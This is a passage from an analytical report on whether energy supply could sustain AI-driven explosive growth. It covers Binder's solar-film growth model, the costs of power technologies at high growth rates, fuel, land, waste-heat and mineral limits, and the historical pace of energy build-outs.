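The calculation gives an upper limit on growth because it omits some requirements, and adding a requirement to an input-output table can only slow growth. Binder fills in the entries for the power system and the plants that build it and sets the rest to zero, so the economy has no cities or computers to power and no other industry runs short. A different design could grow faster than this limit. Binder does not rule out energy production doubling every few days if tiny machines could do all their work on the spot and avoid transmission.

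The figure also applies only to an economy that already has the right factories in the right proportions, and the present economy has none of them. Doubling today's electricity generation with this system in 16 days would mean covering about 140,000 square kilometres with film, or nearly 9,000 a day. In Binder's model of the build-up from the present economy with today's methods, the first doubling takes about four years, roughly 90 times as long.

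A more modest use of the design is to estimate its effect on the growth rate of the whole economy. Binder's tables give a maximum growth rate of 0.48 per year with today's solar panels and about 1.5 with free energy. At 1.5 per year, the film system would use roughly 6% of its output to replace and expand itself. It would therefore bring a solar economy close to the free-energy rate, and other industries would limit its growth, although Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow it much.

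Coordination problems could also slow the whole process. A doubling every 16 days requires thousands of suppliers to deliver within days of each other, with no strikes or failed batches. Binder's model includes an average delay but can't represent a missing part that stops everything downstream. For example, a smelter that waits a month for one transformer loses about two doublings.

### Published responses

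Binder's calculation has drawn few published responses so far, and none of them checks his bill of materials. The most substantial is Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing a technology, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating how long the AI would take to develop it. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of this approach, Binder's work on energy. The paper suggests that future studies say more about the AI itself, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and show how the results change with those assumptions.

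Epoch AI defends this kind of engineering by citing past predictions that proved correct. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they worked. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successes and that a full list of failed proposals might look much worse. The examples also show that a correct calculation can precede a working machine by decades. Tsiolkovsky could not have used his equation to predict when a rocket would reach space.

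Binder also allows for "decades of engineering advances" in the film, the battery and the factories without estimating how long AI researchers would take to make them. Testing whether a film survives a year outdoors takes a year, however many AI workers study the results, unless researchers can trust accelerated tests. A film that had lasted a month in trials could be good enough for a fast-growing economy, which would replace it often anyway. Until such a film existed, the economy would have to expand with existing types of panels and power stations.

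## Comparing energy technologies when labour is automated

Until engineers can make solar film that repays the energy used to make it in days, a fast-growing economy has to choose among power sources that companies can already build and a few they hope to build soon. These sources differ little in energy payback time. Estimates for present-day systems put it at around a year for nearly all of them, and Binder thinks engineers could cut it to days or weeks for solar, fossil and nuclear designs by paring each to the physical minimum. The sources differ more in how much capital a plant ties up, how long it takes to build, and how much power the available fuel or sites can support.

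### The capital behind a delivered watt

A solar farm rated at one kilowatt on a good American site delivers about 300 watts on average, because of nights and clouds. Its capacity factor, the ratio of average to rated output, is therefore about 30%. Dividing a plant's construction cost per rated watt by its capacity factor gives the capital cost per delivered watt, which can be used to compare solar farms with plants that run all day.

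The table gives the levelized cost of the cheapest plants of each kind, taken from Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an investment bank's annual comparison of new American power plants. The levelized cost is the price per megawatt-hour (MWh) at which a plant covers its costs and pays its investors, who in Lazard's main case earn 7.7% a year after tax. Lazard doesn't estimate a cost for solar farms that run through the night, so that row combines its prices for panels and batteries and assumes that 14 hours of each day's supply pass through a battery.

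| Technology | Capital per delivered watt | Building time (years) | Levelized cost today (per MWh) | Cost at 30% growth (per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined cycle | $1.6–7.0 | 2 | $51 | $90 |
| Onshore wind | $3.5–9.2 | 1.5 | $37 | $130 |
| Solar without storage | $4.2–9.3 | 1–1.5 | $40 | $145 |
| Coal | $4.1–11.4 | 5–5.5 | $72 | $260 |
| Geothermal | $5.7–8.3 | 3 | $67 | $265 |
| Solar with a night's storage | $8.2–15.2 | 1–1.5 | about $80 | $290 |
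| Offshore wind | $10.2–15.8 | 2 | $105 | $410 |
| Nuclear fission | $13.1–19.7 | 7 | $175 | $1,000 |

The last column adjusts the costs to an economy that grows by 30% a year, where a power plant has to earn 30%, like any other investment. Capital also waits for half the building time on average, so the yearly charge on each delivered watt is

K × 1.3^(b/2) × 0.26

where K is the capital cost per delivered watt and b is the building time in years. A delivered watt supplies 8.76 kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing the charge by that amount, then adding fuel and maintenance, gives the cost per megawatt-hour.

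The change puts nuclear power at the greatest disadvantage. Its electricity costs about four times as much as solar power without storage today, and would cost about seven times as much at 30% growth. Lazard finds the same tendency at ordinary interest rates. When investors' required return rises from 4.2% to 10%, the average cost of nuclear power more than doubles, from $130 to $291 per megawatt-hour, while solar rises from $53 to $83 and gas from $74 to $105. The nuclear figures are based on units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, a notoriously troubled project and the most recent reactors that an American utility has finished. A reactor that cost $5,000 per kilowatt and took three years to build would supply power at about $265 under 30% growth, slightly less than solar with a night's storage.

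Gas looks cheap partly because the column holds the price of fuel constant. Gas wells and pipelines are capital too, and their owners would want the same 30% return. But even if the fuel cost five times as much, the total would be about $180, still well below solar with storage.

The US Energy Information Administration's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that comparing technologies by levelized cost is misleading. Once a grid has many solar panels, a kilowatt-hour is worth less at noon than at night. In Texas, the grid operator counts only 17% of a solar farm's capacity as available in the hours when supply is tightest. Lazard adds the cost of building backup capacity for the other 83%, which comes to $62 per MWh on top of solar's $73. That is a fair way to price solar on today's grids, but an economy that had given up gas could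 not buy backup at that price.

### Growth rates with one technology for the whole grid

In an appendix to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast the automated American economy could grow if one technology supplied all its power. He splits each technology's cost into the products it requires (solar modules count mostly as electronics, wind towers as primary metals), adds these power industries to his input-output tables and solves for the von Neumann growth rate again. The cost projections come from the 2024 edition of a US government laboratory's baseline. The last column of the table shows the result of applying his consumption rule from earlier, with the same parameters, to the growth rates for 2030.

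| Source of all power | Maximum rate, 2023 costs (per year) | 2030 costs | 2035 costs | Annual growth after consumption, 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-heavy mix | 0.79 | – | – | 58% |
| The same, with oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | – | – | 38% |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 47% |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 44% |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 31% |
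| Solar with 4-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 26% |

Nuclear power ranks ahead of solar with batteries in Binder's growth rates by technology, the reverse of their order in the cost table. The projections assume reactors much cheaper than Vogtle. The rates also leave out construction lags, which would reduce growth far more for a seven-year project than for a one-year project. By 2035 the gap between nuclear and solar with batteries is only 0.02 per year, so even a modest reduction for delay would close it.

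The reliability of the solar row depends on whether "4-hour" storage means four hours of a solar farm's peak output or of its average output. Four hours of peak output is 13 to 20 hours of average output, enough for a night but not for a cloudy week. If the batteries instead held four hours of average output, a night would take more than three times as much storage. A linear extrapolation of Binder's figures would then give a maximum rate of about 0.27 per year at 2035 costs, or 30% growth with nothing left for consumption. Solar's prospects therefore depend at least as much on batteries as on panels.

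Newer cost estimates might shift these rates a little. The laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), released an update in September 2026 (Frank 2026, *Electricity Annual Technology Baseline 2025 Update Now Available*). NLR's *Changes in 2025* lists higher capital costs for every gas and coal technology, and revised battery costs. Lazard has also found developers quoting $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt for gas plants due after 2028, compared with $1,450 to $2,100 in its main estimate.

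### How far oil, gas and coal would stretch

Fossil fuels give the fastest growth in Binder's table, but their supply limits how long that growth can last. Binder estimates this limit from the fuel used to build today's buildings and machines. By the end of 2024, people had extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. He attributes roughly a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, to building today's capital stock. Adding a second stock of the same size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, since vehicles and chemical plants would keep using oil in the meantime. A stock five times today's would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than the remaining recoverable supply.

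Companies would pay more for each barrel well before that. By Binder's figures, oil breaks even at $27 a barrel from onshore fields in the Middle East, $55 from American shale and $90 from the Arctic.

The speed of extraction would probably limit growth before the size of the reserves did. At the current rate of about 100 million barrels a day, pumping 700 billion barrels would take 19 years. At 30% growth, the capital stock would have to double in 2.6 years, and doing that with as much oil as Binder estimates would require pumping seven to ten times as fast as the world does now. Builders could probably manage with less, because much of the oil in his estimate went into less efficient methods. They could also make liquid fuel from coal or gas, as companies already do commercially. But oil is a poor candidate for the main fuel of explosive growth, even for a single doubling.

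Natural gas could support more growth than oil, because people have used only 16% of the recoverable total. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take about 75 trillion of the remaining 790 trillion cubic metres. Growing it to five times its current size would take about 300 trillion, and to ten times about 675 trillion. At ten times, extracting each unit of gas would take three to four times as much capital as it does now. He puts the geological limit at eight to ten times today's capital stock. In the next appendix he writes that neither oil nor gas could sustain much more than a doubling, but his figures support this only for oil.

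At 30% growth a year, a capital stock that kept pace with output would be eight to ten times its present size after eight or nine years. The calculation assumes that gas keeps its present role. If gas also replaced oil and coal, it would run short sooner.

Coal would outlast both. Recoverable resources exceed 10,000 billion tonnes, and people have mined about 400 billion. Coal would cost more as mines went deeper, and Binder expects each tonne to need four times as much capital once the capital stock had grown tenfold. He estimates that building today's stock again would take about 130 billion tonnes of coal, so adding nine more would take nearly 1,200 billion. Burning that much would release well over 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as people have emitted since 1850, and would warm the planet by roughly another 1°C. Running the new factories on coal would add further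 emissions and warming. Binder calls the result catastrophic for the climate, which gives governments a reason to forbid it but does not physically limit growth.

The case for starting with gas is still strong. For AI's nearer-term needs, NCEA expects gas to supply most of the new power until about 2030, with American gas production rising by 10% to 20%. It argues that this is technically feasible, even with a similar rise in demand from export terminals, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. It expects nuclear and solar power to take over later because their supporting infrastructure takes longer to build. That is true of reactors, but Lazard's building times are shorter for solar than for gas. A self-reproducing economy could also use gas for a short period to power its first solar factories.

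### Reactors, rivers and orbit

The table compares the remaining options by where workers would do most of the building and by a rough estimate of the most power each could supply.

| Source | Where most of the building happens | Resource ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Solar on the ground | Factories, with quick assembly on site | By Binder's figures, about 300 times current energy use if panels covered all land |
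| Wind | Factories, with foundations on site | Too low for a much larger economy, in Binder's view |
| Hydropower | On site | About 1.7 TW |
| Geothermal | Wells on site | Few hot sites near the surface, many more at depth |
| Fission | On site | Known uranium could match today's electricity output for about 11 years in ordinary reactors |
| Fusion | On site, for the designs now under construction | Practically unlimited fuel |
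| Solar in space | Factories and launch sites | More than all the sunlight that reaches Earth |

Known uranium deposits would last about 11 years if ordinary reactors generated all of today's electricity. These deposits hold about 8 million tonnes. In 2025, reactors generated about 0.33 TW, and they use roughly 65,000 tonnes of uranium a year. Breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into fuel, could multiply the supply many times over, and the oceans contain far more uranium than the known deposits. Neither breeder reactors nor seawater extraction has operated at anything like the necessary scale, so explosive growth powered by nuclear energy would soon need one of these technologies too.

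Fusion would remove the fuel limit, but no fusion plant has yet sold electricity, so its cost is guesswork. Most designs would use the heat to make steam and drive turbines, as fission plants do, so they would need much of the same equipment even if the reactor were cheap. Binder expects fusion plants to be large and slow to build, with worse delays than fission plants.

Hydropower already supplies about 0.5 TW, and its ceiling of about 1.7 TW is less than half of today's electricity output. Dams might be more useful for storage. Pumped storage moves water uphill when power is plentiful and lets it run down through turbines later. NLR's count of possible sites now includes those where a ring-shaped concrete dam could enclose the reservoir, which widens the choice of locations.

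Geothermal plants run day and night, and those built where hot rock and water lie close to the surface cost less per delivered watt than solar with storage. Such sites are rare, but new drilling methods could open up ordinary rock at greater depth. Lazard gives plants that use these methods an illustrative capital cost of $7,000 per kilowatt, or about $8 per delivered watt if they run as steadily as existing geothermal plants. That is close to the cost of solar with a night's storage, and robots that made drilling cheaper would lower the cost of geothermal.

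Solar panels in orbit avoid nights and clouds, and receive about 1,360 watts per square metre almost all the time, roughly seven times the average for a sunny site on the ground. The obstacle is the price of launch. If a complete solar array delivers 100 watts per kilogram and a launch costs $1,500 per kilogram, which is near the lowest price on offer, getting the array to orbit costs $15 per delivered watt. That is more than the cheapest solar farm with a night's storage, even without counting the price of the panels. The energy needed for launch is less of a problem. A large reusable rocket would burn on the order of 500 megajoules of fuel per kilogram carried, which the array would generate in about two months.

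Those figures apply to power that computers use in orbit. Beaming it to the ground might lose half of it and would need transmitters and large receiving stations. The equipment for each terawatt would also weigh 10 million tonnes, which would take 100,000 launches of 100 tonnes each. Space solar might become important if launch prices fell tenfold, but it is unlikely to be an early source of power.

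### What robots would save

Automation would cut costs most for the energy technologies that use the most labour. In coal mining, for example, Binder reports that surface mines in the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, produce 29 tonnes per miner-hour and sell coal at $11 a short ton. Underground mines in Appalachia produce 2.4 tonnes per miner-hour, and their coal costs more than $60 a short ton. If a miner costs $60 an hour with benefits, labour makes up about 17% of the price on the surface and nearly 40% underground. Cheap robots would narrow the price gap and make deeper seams more attractive.

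Automating labour would probably cut the cost of reactors more than that of solar farms. Vogtle employed about 9,000 people on site at its peak, whereas most of the work for a solar farm is done in factories that already use few people. If robots did human work at a tenth of the cost, and wages made up 30% of the cost of solar with a night's storage, then wages would have to make up about 50% to 60% of a reactor's cost for nuclear power to match solar's cost per delivered watt. That share is possible, particularly if it includes wages in steel, concrete and engineering. But wages are part of the cost of every supply chain, including those for glass and batteries, so the true shares may be closer together than on-site employment suggests.

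Field evidence on construction robots is thin. The best case comes from the Bellefield solar project in California, where Maximo, a robotics company owned by the power company AES, has used robots to install 100 megawatts of panels. According to Future Timeline's *Robots double the speed of solar farm construction* (2026), four robots worked together alongside human technicians, and crews installed up to 24 panels per hour per person, nearly double the usual rate in the region. Maximo also claims to have halved installation spending. It had installed only about 10 megawatts by 2024 and plans to reach 5,000 within a few years. These are the company's own figures, and "up to" suggests that 24 panels is a peak rate, not an average.

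Using robots to lay panels saves little money. A crew without robots places about 12 panels per person-hour, which at $60 an hour comes to $5 a panel. Robots that double the rate would save $2.50 a panel, on a farm where each 500-watt panel's share of the total cost is at least $625. Laying panels is not much of a labour bottleneck either. One terawatt of delivered solar power takes about 4 TW of panels, which crews working at the Bellefield rate could place in about 170,000 worker-years. Most of the remaining time and money goes on posts, trenches, wiring and the grid connection, and the Bellefield figures give little information about those. They do show that robots can do repetitive outdoor work on a commercial site, which gives some support to the scenarios in which robots do the rest.

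### Learning rates

A technology's learning rate is the percentage by which its unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, costs halve after about three doublings. The price of solar modules has fallen by roughly 20% to 25% per doubling since the 1970s, and the price of lithium-ion battery cells by about 20%. Reactors in the United States instead became more expensive as utilities built more of them, although South Korea and China have built theirs far more cheaply.

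With production growing at 30% a year, a 20% learning rate lowers costs by about 8% a year, or 57% over a decade. If panels, batteries and everything else in a solar farm kept to that pace, power from solar with a night's storage would fall from $290 per MWh to about $125 at 30% growth. That is a big assumption, because modules and cells are only part of a plant, and other parts have not become cheaper so steadily. In Lazard's records, the average cost of power from large American solar farms fell from $359 per MWh in 2009 to $36 in 2021, then rose to $69 in 2026. Storage costs have risen by 39% since 2020. Lazard blames higher capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supply-chain problems. Some of the rise is also general inflation, and American tariffs are not a physical limit, but these records show that a module's learning rate is a poor predictor of a power plant's cost.

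Nuclear power might still get cheaper as more reactors are built. Lazard assumes, based on a suggestion from industry experts, that Vogtle's second new reactor cost about 30% less than its first. If every later doubling in the number of reactors saved another 30%, the fifth would cost about $7,700 per kilowatt, or about as much per delivered watt as solar with a night's storage. But this extrapolates from only two reactors, which shared a site and a workforce. Small modular reactors, which companies hope to make in factories, are meant to get cheaper faster. Lazard's illustrative estimate for the first few is $214 per MWh, almost exactly Vogtle's average.

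Reactor builders also learn slowly because each plant takes years to build. An industry with a seven-year building time finishes one generation of plants in a decade and can apply its lessons only to the next, while solar manufacturers can change their designs every year. Casey Handmer, founder of the energy company Terraform Industries, argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Does that mean they'll win AGI?* that solar will supply a major part of the hundreds of gigawatts that AI may need over the next decade. The speed of solar factories is probably the best reason to agree with him, and it matters more the faster the economy grows.

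Nobody knows whether learning rates would hold at much higher growth, but solar power offers better evidence than most industries. Its capacity has grown by more than 30% a year on average since 2000, so its learning rate comes from a period of very fast growth. But for most of that time the industry was small enough to buy glass, silver and aluminium without raising their prices much. If the whole economy grew by 30% a year, supplies of those materials would have to grow at the same pace.

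At the speeds of growth in Binder's tables, manufacturers would also have little time to learn how their products age. If the number of solar panels doubled every year, the average panel would be less than a year and a half old, and companies would have to commit to each new design before seeing how the last one aged.

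## Physical ceilings on how long energy growth can last

Even if manufacturers learned to build panels and reactors much faster, physical limits such as the amount of sunlight that reaches Earth would eventually cap energy supply. These limits would not prevent 30% growth from starting, because the first year would need about 6 TW of extra supply, a thousandth of what solar panels on all the world's land could generate. But they do limit how many years the growth could last, because energy use that grows 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years.

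### Sunlight and land

Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre directly facing the Sun, and Earth intercepts it over a disc of 128 million square kilometres. Earth therefore receives about 173,000 TW, or 8,300 times the 20.8 TW that people use now. This ratio matches the 0.01% cited earlier from Erdil and Besiroglu. Their thousandfold estimate is lower because they put sunlight at about a quarter of the standard figure and energy use at about twice the IEA's.

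Solar panels on land would miss most of this sunlight. Clouds, air and ground reflect 30% of it back to space, and most of the rest falls on the oceans. Resilience's *Galactic-scale energy* assumes that panels cover all land, 28% of the globe, and turn a fifth of the absorbed light into electricity, which gives about 7,000 TW. Binder's figure of 6,000 TW assumes that his plastic film covers all 149 million square kilometres of land and that all of it is as sunny as his assumed site, which overstates output in Siberia and Antarctica. After losses in batteries and power lines, customers would receive closer to 4,000 TW.

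People would object to solar panels long before the panels covered all land. If solar supplied all energy and demand grew by 30% a year, panels would take up as much space as the world's towns and cities after about four years. After about 13 years they would cover a tenth of all land, roughly the area now used for crops. They would cover the rest nine years later.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now, or around 60,000 TW. This would require covering the entire planet, including the oceans, with panels of about 50% efficiency. The estimate is ten times the figure for land, but at 30% annual growth, energy use increases tenfold in only about nine years.

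### From 20 TW to the ceiling

The number of years until energy use reaches a ceiling is

years = ln(ceiling ÷ current use) ÷ growth rate per year

where ln is the natural logarithm and the growth rate is continuous. The table starts from 20.8 TW.

| Energy use | TW | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 times today's | 1,000 | 131 | 15 | 6 |
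| Film on all land, after losses | 4,000 | 178 | 20 | 8 |
| Film on all land, before losses | 6,000 | 192 | 22 | 8 |
| Solar estimate of Davidson and colleagues | 60,000 | 270 | 30 | 11 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 | 305 | 34 | 13 |

If energy intensity stayed constant, the economy would be almost 300 times its present size when it reached the land ceiling. Switching everything from fuel to electricity would delay reaching that ceiling by up to four years, the one-off gain calculated earlier.

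Solar power starts from a much lower base than 20.8 TW. According to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, solar installations take in about 1.2 TW of sunlight and turn 0.24 TW of it into electricity. If that output grew by 30% a year, it would take 17 years to match today's total energy use and 39 to reach 6,000 TW. The 22-year figure in the table therefore holds only if other sources supply much of the early growth, or if solar grows far faster than 30% a year until it catches up.

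### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel release heat that would otherwise stay locked up, so using them adds to the heat the planet has to shed. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this extra heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added. At 30% annual growth, waste heat from fuels would reach 2.7 watts per square metre in about 16 years.

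A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so Earth's surface has to warm by about 0.25%, or 0.7°C, to shed 1% more heat. Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW of sunlight, so each extra 1,200 TW from fuels warms the surface by about 0.7°C. Balbi and Lingam's equation gives warming of 0.6°C for 1,000 TW of fuel use, 3.5°C for 6,000 TW and 6°C for 10,000 TW. These figures are probably too low, because when Balbi and Lingam compared the equation with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36°C where the simulations gave 0.44°C to 0.54°C.

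One modelling study found that warming of 6°C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At 12°C, large parts of the planet could become too hot for humans and other mammals. At around 42°C, Earth would start losing its water to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that energy use growing by about 1% a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) estimates that waste heat from non-renewable energy could warm the planet by about 3°C within a few hundred years. If energy use grew by 30% a year, warming would reach 3°C in 21 years and 6°C in 24.

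Oil, gas and coal could not supply 10,000 TW for long, so in practice this limit applies to an economy that runs on fusion or advanced fission. Such an economy would reach it sooner than the table suggests, because a reactor releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Reactors delivering 6,000 TW of electricity would warm the planet by about 10°C.

Solar panels add much less heat, because the sunlight they absorb would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only by being darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly efficient panels would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they collected. Real panels need more area for the same power. At 20% efficiency, the same equation gives about 1.5 watts of extra heat per watt delivered, half as much as a reactor. This estimate is about right for pale desert but far too high for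 forest, which is nearly as dark as a panel.

80,000 Hours, in its introduction to an interview with Shulman, describes Earth's ability to release waste heat as the hardest limit to engineer around. An economy that runs on sunlight would probably run out of land first. Solar power collected in orbit would avoid both limits if it were used in space, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it could raise energy capture another billionfold. Power beamed to the ground, however, would add heat just as fuel does.

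### Nachtrieb and Smith's five limits

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) extends this kind of calculation far beyond Earth. It starts from energy use of 633 exajoules a year and calculates when growth at a constant rate would reach each of five limits. The table lists these times. The first two columns of years follow from the paper's figures, and the last applies its equations to 30% annual growth.

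| Limit | What happens | Years at 0.03 per year | Years at 0.15 per year | Years at 0.26 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable supply | Energy use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 302 | 60 | 35 |
| Kelvin limit | Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 333 | 67 | 38 |
| Non-renewable supply | Fusion has used all the deuterium in the oceans | 680 | 147 | 86 |
| Dyson limit | Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 1,020 | 204 | 117 |
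| Asimov limit | People would have to reach new stars faster than light | 1,343 | 237 | 129 |

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans holds over 20 million times as much energy as all coal, oil, gas and uranium combined. Yet if energy use grew 15% a year, this supply would run out only 80 years after the planet boiled.

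The 15% comes from data centres, whose electricity use has grown at that rate for the past five years. But AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the table applies the 15% rate to all energy use from the start. If only AI's energy use grew that fast, it would take a little over 100 years to reach the Kelvin limit instead of 67. Nachtrieb and Smith also simulate AI's energy demand growing at 15% a year and the rest at 2%. In that simulation, solar panels cover the planet's surface by about 2100 and the deuterium runs out in 2200. The simulation evidently leaves out waste heat, which would boil the oceans long before the deuterium ran out.

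A smaller problem with the Kelvin limit is that its date matches a starting temperature of about −19°C, at which Earth as a whole radiates to space, but the surface averages about 15°C. Starting from 15°C shortens the limit from 67 years to 62. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that 67 years is an upper bound, because Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached boiling point. If all energy use grew 15% a year, warming would pass 6°C after about 42 years.

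None of these corrections changes the dates much, because the calculation takes the logarithm of the ceiling. If a resource were ten times as large as estimated, it would last only 15 years longer at 15% growth and nine years longer at 30%. Nachtrieb and Smith are therefore right that uncertainty about the amount of coal or uranium hardly matters. But the dates then depend almost entirely on the growth rate, which they assume never changes. Energy use grew by about 2% a year from 1964 to 2024. They list reasons why AI's demand might slow, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data, but neither their formula nor the fixed growth rates in their simulation account for them.

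Their dates are best read as the latest years by which growth must slow, not as forecasts. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the two conclude that if AI keeps growing, the obvious next step is to collect solar power in space. Slower growth would also keep energy use within the limits.

### Minerals for the solar design

An economy that relied on Binder's solar film could run short of some materials before it ran out of land. He compared the minerals his system needs at 18, 100, 1,000 and 6,000 TW with the world's reserves (deposits that companies can profitably mine at today's prices) and resources (which also include deposits they might mine later). He concludes that iodine and caesium would exceed reserves near 100 TW and tin near 1,000 TW. Dividing his figures for reserves by the amount needed per terawatt gives lower thresholds for all three. The table assumes that this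 system supplies all energy and that demand grows by 30% a year.

| Element | Main use in the design | Exceeds reserves at | Exceeds resources at | Years until reserves run short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Perovskite film | 60 TW | no estimate | 4 |
| Iodine | Perovskite film | 70 TW | not before land runs out | 5 |
| Tin | Perovskite film | 490 TW | no estimate | 12 |
| Nickel | Batteries | 540 TW | 1,350 TW | 12 |
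| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 TW | 1,700 TW | 15 |
| Iron | Towers and batteries | 3,200 TW | 9,500 TW | 19 |

Reserves grow when prices rise or companies find new deposits. Iodine is plentiful in seawater, though extracting it from there would cost more. Caesium may be harder to replace, but Binder expects engineers could design a film without it. In his interview with Moorhouse, he argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth.

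The film lasts only a year, so recycling is essential. At 30% growth a year, the total film ever made would be 4.3 times the amount in use at any moment. Without recycling, cumulative caesium use would therefore exceed reserves at about 14 TW, which is less than the world's current energy use.

Binder's conclusions also look too optimistic for copper and nickel. By his own figures, the system would use up all known copper resources at 1,700 TW, when panels covered less than half the land, though he writes that copper would run short only after they covered most of it. Covering all the land would take about 3.5 times the copper that geologists have identified. Nickel, which he counts among the abundant elements, would run short even sooner. These totals leave out everything that would use the power, such as robots, motors and household wiring.

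Copper mines might not be able to expand fast enough, even with plenty of copper left in the ground. The first year of 30% growth would take about 5.5 million tonnes for the power system alone, roughly a quarter of what the world's mines now produce in a year, and that amount would rise by 30% every year after.

Falling ore grades matter less than the Chilean figures given earlier might suggest. If the grade halved, miners would have to crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. But copper accounts for only about 4% of the energy used to build Binder's system. If copper took ten times as much energy to produce, the energy payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 14. Poorer ore would also require more trucks, crushers and waste dumps, but growth is not very sensitive to the capital that metal mines need, as Binder's input-output results showed.

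Builders could also replace much of the copper with aluminium, which Binder's long-distance lines already use. Aluminium conducts about 60% as well as copper for the same thickness but weighs less than a third as much, so a wire with the same resistance needs about half the weight. By Binder's figures, aluminium takes 76 MJ per kilogram to make and copper 37, so the two wires would take almost the same energy to make. The aluminium wire would be thicker, which matters little in a cable but more in a converter, whose iron core would have to be larger to fit the windings.

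## The fastest energy build-outs on record

Available sunlight and land could support about two decades of 30% annual growth in energy use, but no large economy has ever expanded its total energy supply that fast for long. World energy use grew by about 2.2% a year over the 20th century, and average growth stayed below 5% a year in every decade. This record is the strongest energy-related evidence for doubting that AI could bring explosive growth.

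### World growth by decade

The growth rates up to 2000 are calculated from estimates in Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*, which include firewood and crop waste. The last two rows use rounded figures from modern statistics, which count some sources differently.

| Decade | Growth in world energy use per year | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 2.5% | Coal expands in Europe and North America |
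| 1910s | 0.1% | First World War |
| 1920s | 1.6% | Recovery |
| 1930s | 1.0% | Depression |
| 1940s | 1.6% | Second World War and recovery |
| 1950s | 4.4% | Post-war boom |
| 1960s | 4.6% | Post-war boom, cheap oil |
| 1970s | 2.9% | Oil price shocks |
| 1980s | 1.7% | Efficiency gains, slower growth |
| 1990s | 1.2% | Collapse of Soviet industry |
| 2000s | about 2.5% | China industrialises |
| 2010s | about 1% | Decade ends in the pandemic |

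Even at its 1960s growth rate, energy use would take 15 years to double, compared with 2.6 years at 30% growth. Our World in Data's *Energy Production and Consumption* (2020, revised August 2026) puts current growth at 1% to 2% a year. Electricity has grown a little faster, by 2.9% a year in the recent data that Nachtrieb and Smith cite.

Energy use has grown faster in some regions than in the world as a whole. In the 1950s, it grew by about 7% a year in Asia and 7.5% in Eastern Europe. Asia's coal use more than quadrupled that decade, growing 16% a year, mostly because China was trying to industrialise rapidly. That campaign ended in famine, and Asia's coal use rose by only about 10% in the whole of the 1960s. Chinese statistics from those years are also unreliable.

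### Smil on energy transitions

Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar, has made the best-known case that energy systems change slowly. In Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* (2014), he measures each transition from the year a fuel reached 5% of world supply. Coal reached 5% around 1840 and 50% by 1900. Oil reached 5% in 1915 and took about 40 years to reach 25%. Natural gas reached 5% around 1930 and took about 55 years to reach 25%. Smil concludes that a new source takes two to three generations, or 50 to 75 years, to win a large share of the market.

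Smil expects the move away from fossil fuels to be slow because the energy system is huge, wind and solar power are intermittent, and companies will not abandon fossil-fuel equipment worth at least $20 trillion. He also lists optimists who were wrong, such as Amory Lovins, who claimed in 1976 that small renewable sources would supply a third of America's energy by 2000. In *Energy Transitions*, Smil (2020) still expected a "gradual, multidecadal" change.

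Solar output has grown by about 27% a year since 2014, whereas oil grew by about 9% a year between 1890 and 1910, when its share of world energy was similarly small. This contradicts Smil's 2014 article, which said that renewables were not taking off any faster than earlier fuels had and that there was no reason to expect them to. Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016) describes 9% a year as the fastest long-run growth that a new source could achieve on Smil's view, and suggests that solar could keep growing at 40% a year and supply half the world's energy within about 16 years. That was too optimistic, as solar output rose about eightfold in the next nine years, whereas growth of 40% a year would have raised it twentyfold.

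A more basic problem with applying Smil's timetable to explosive growth is that he measures how long a new source takes to win market share from old ones, while a growing economy can keep its old power stations as it adds new ones. Old equipment would also matter less each year. After a decade of 30% annual growth, the original equipment would make up about 7% of the total. His point about scale still applies in full, though.

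### Sceptics on AI

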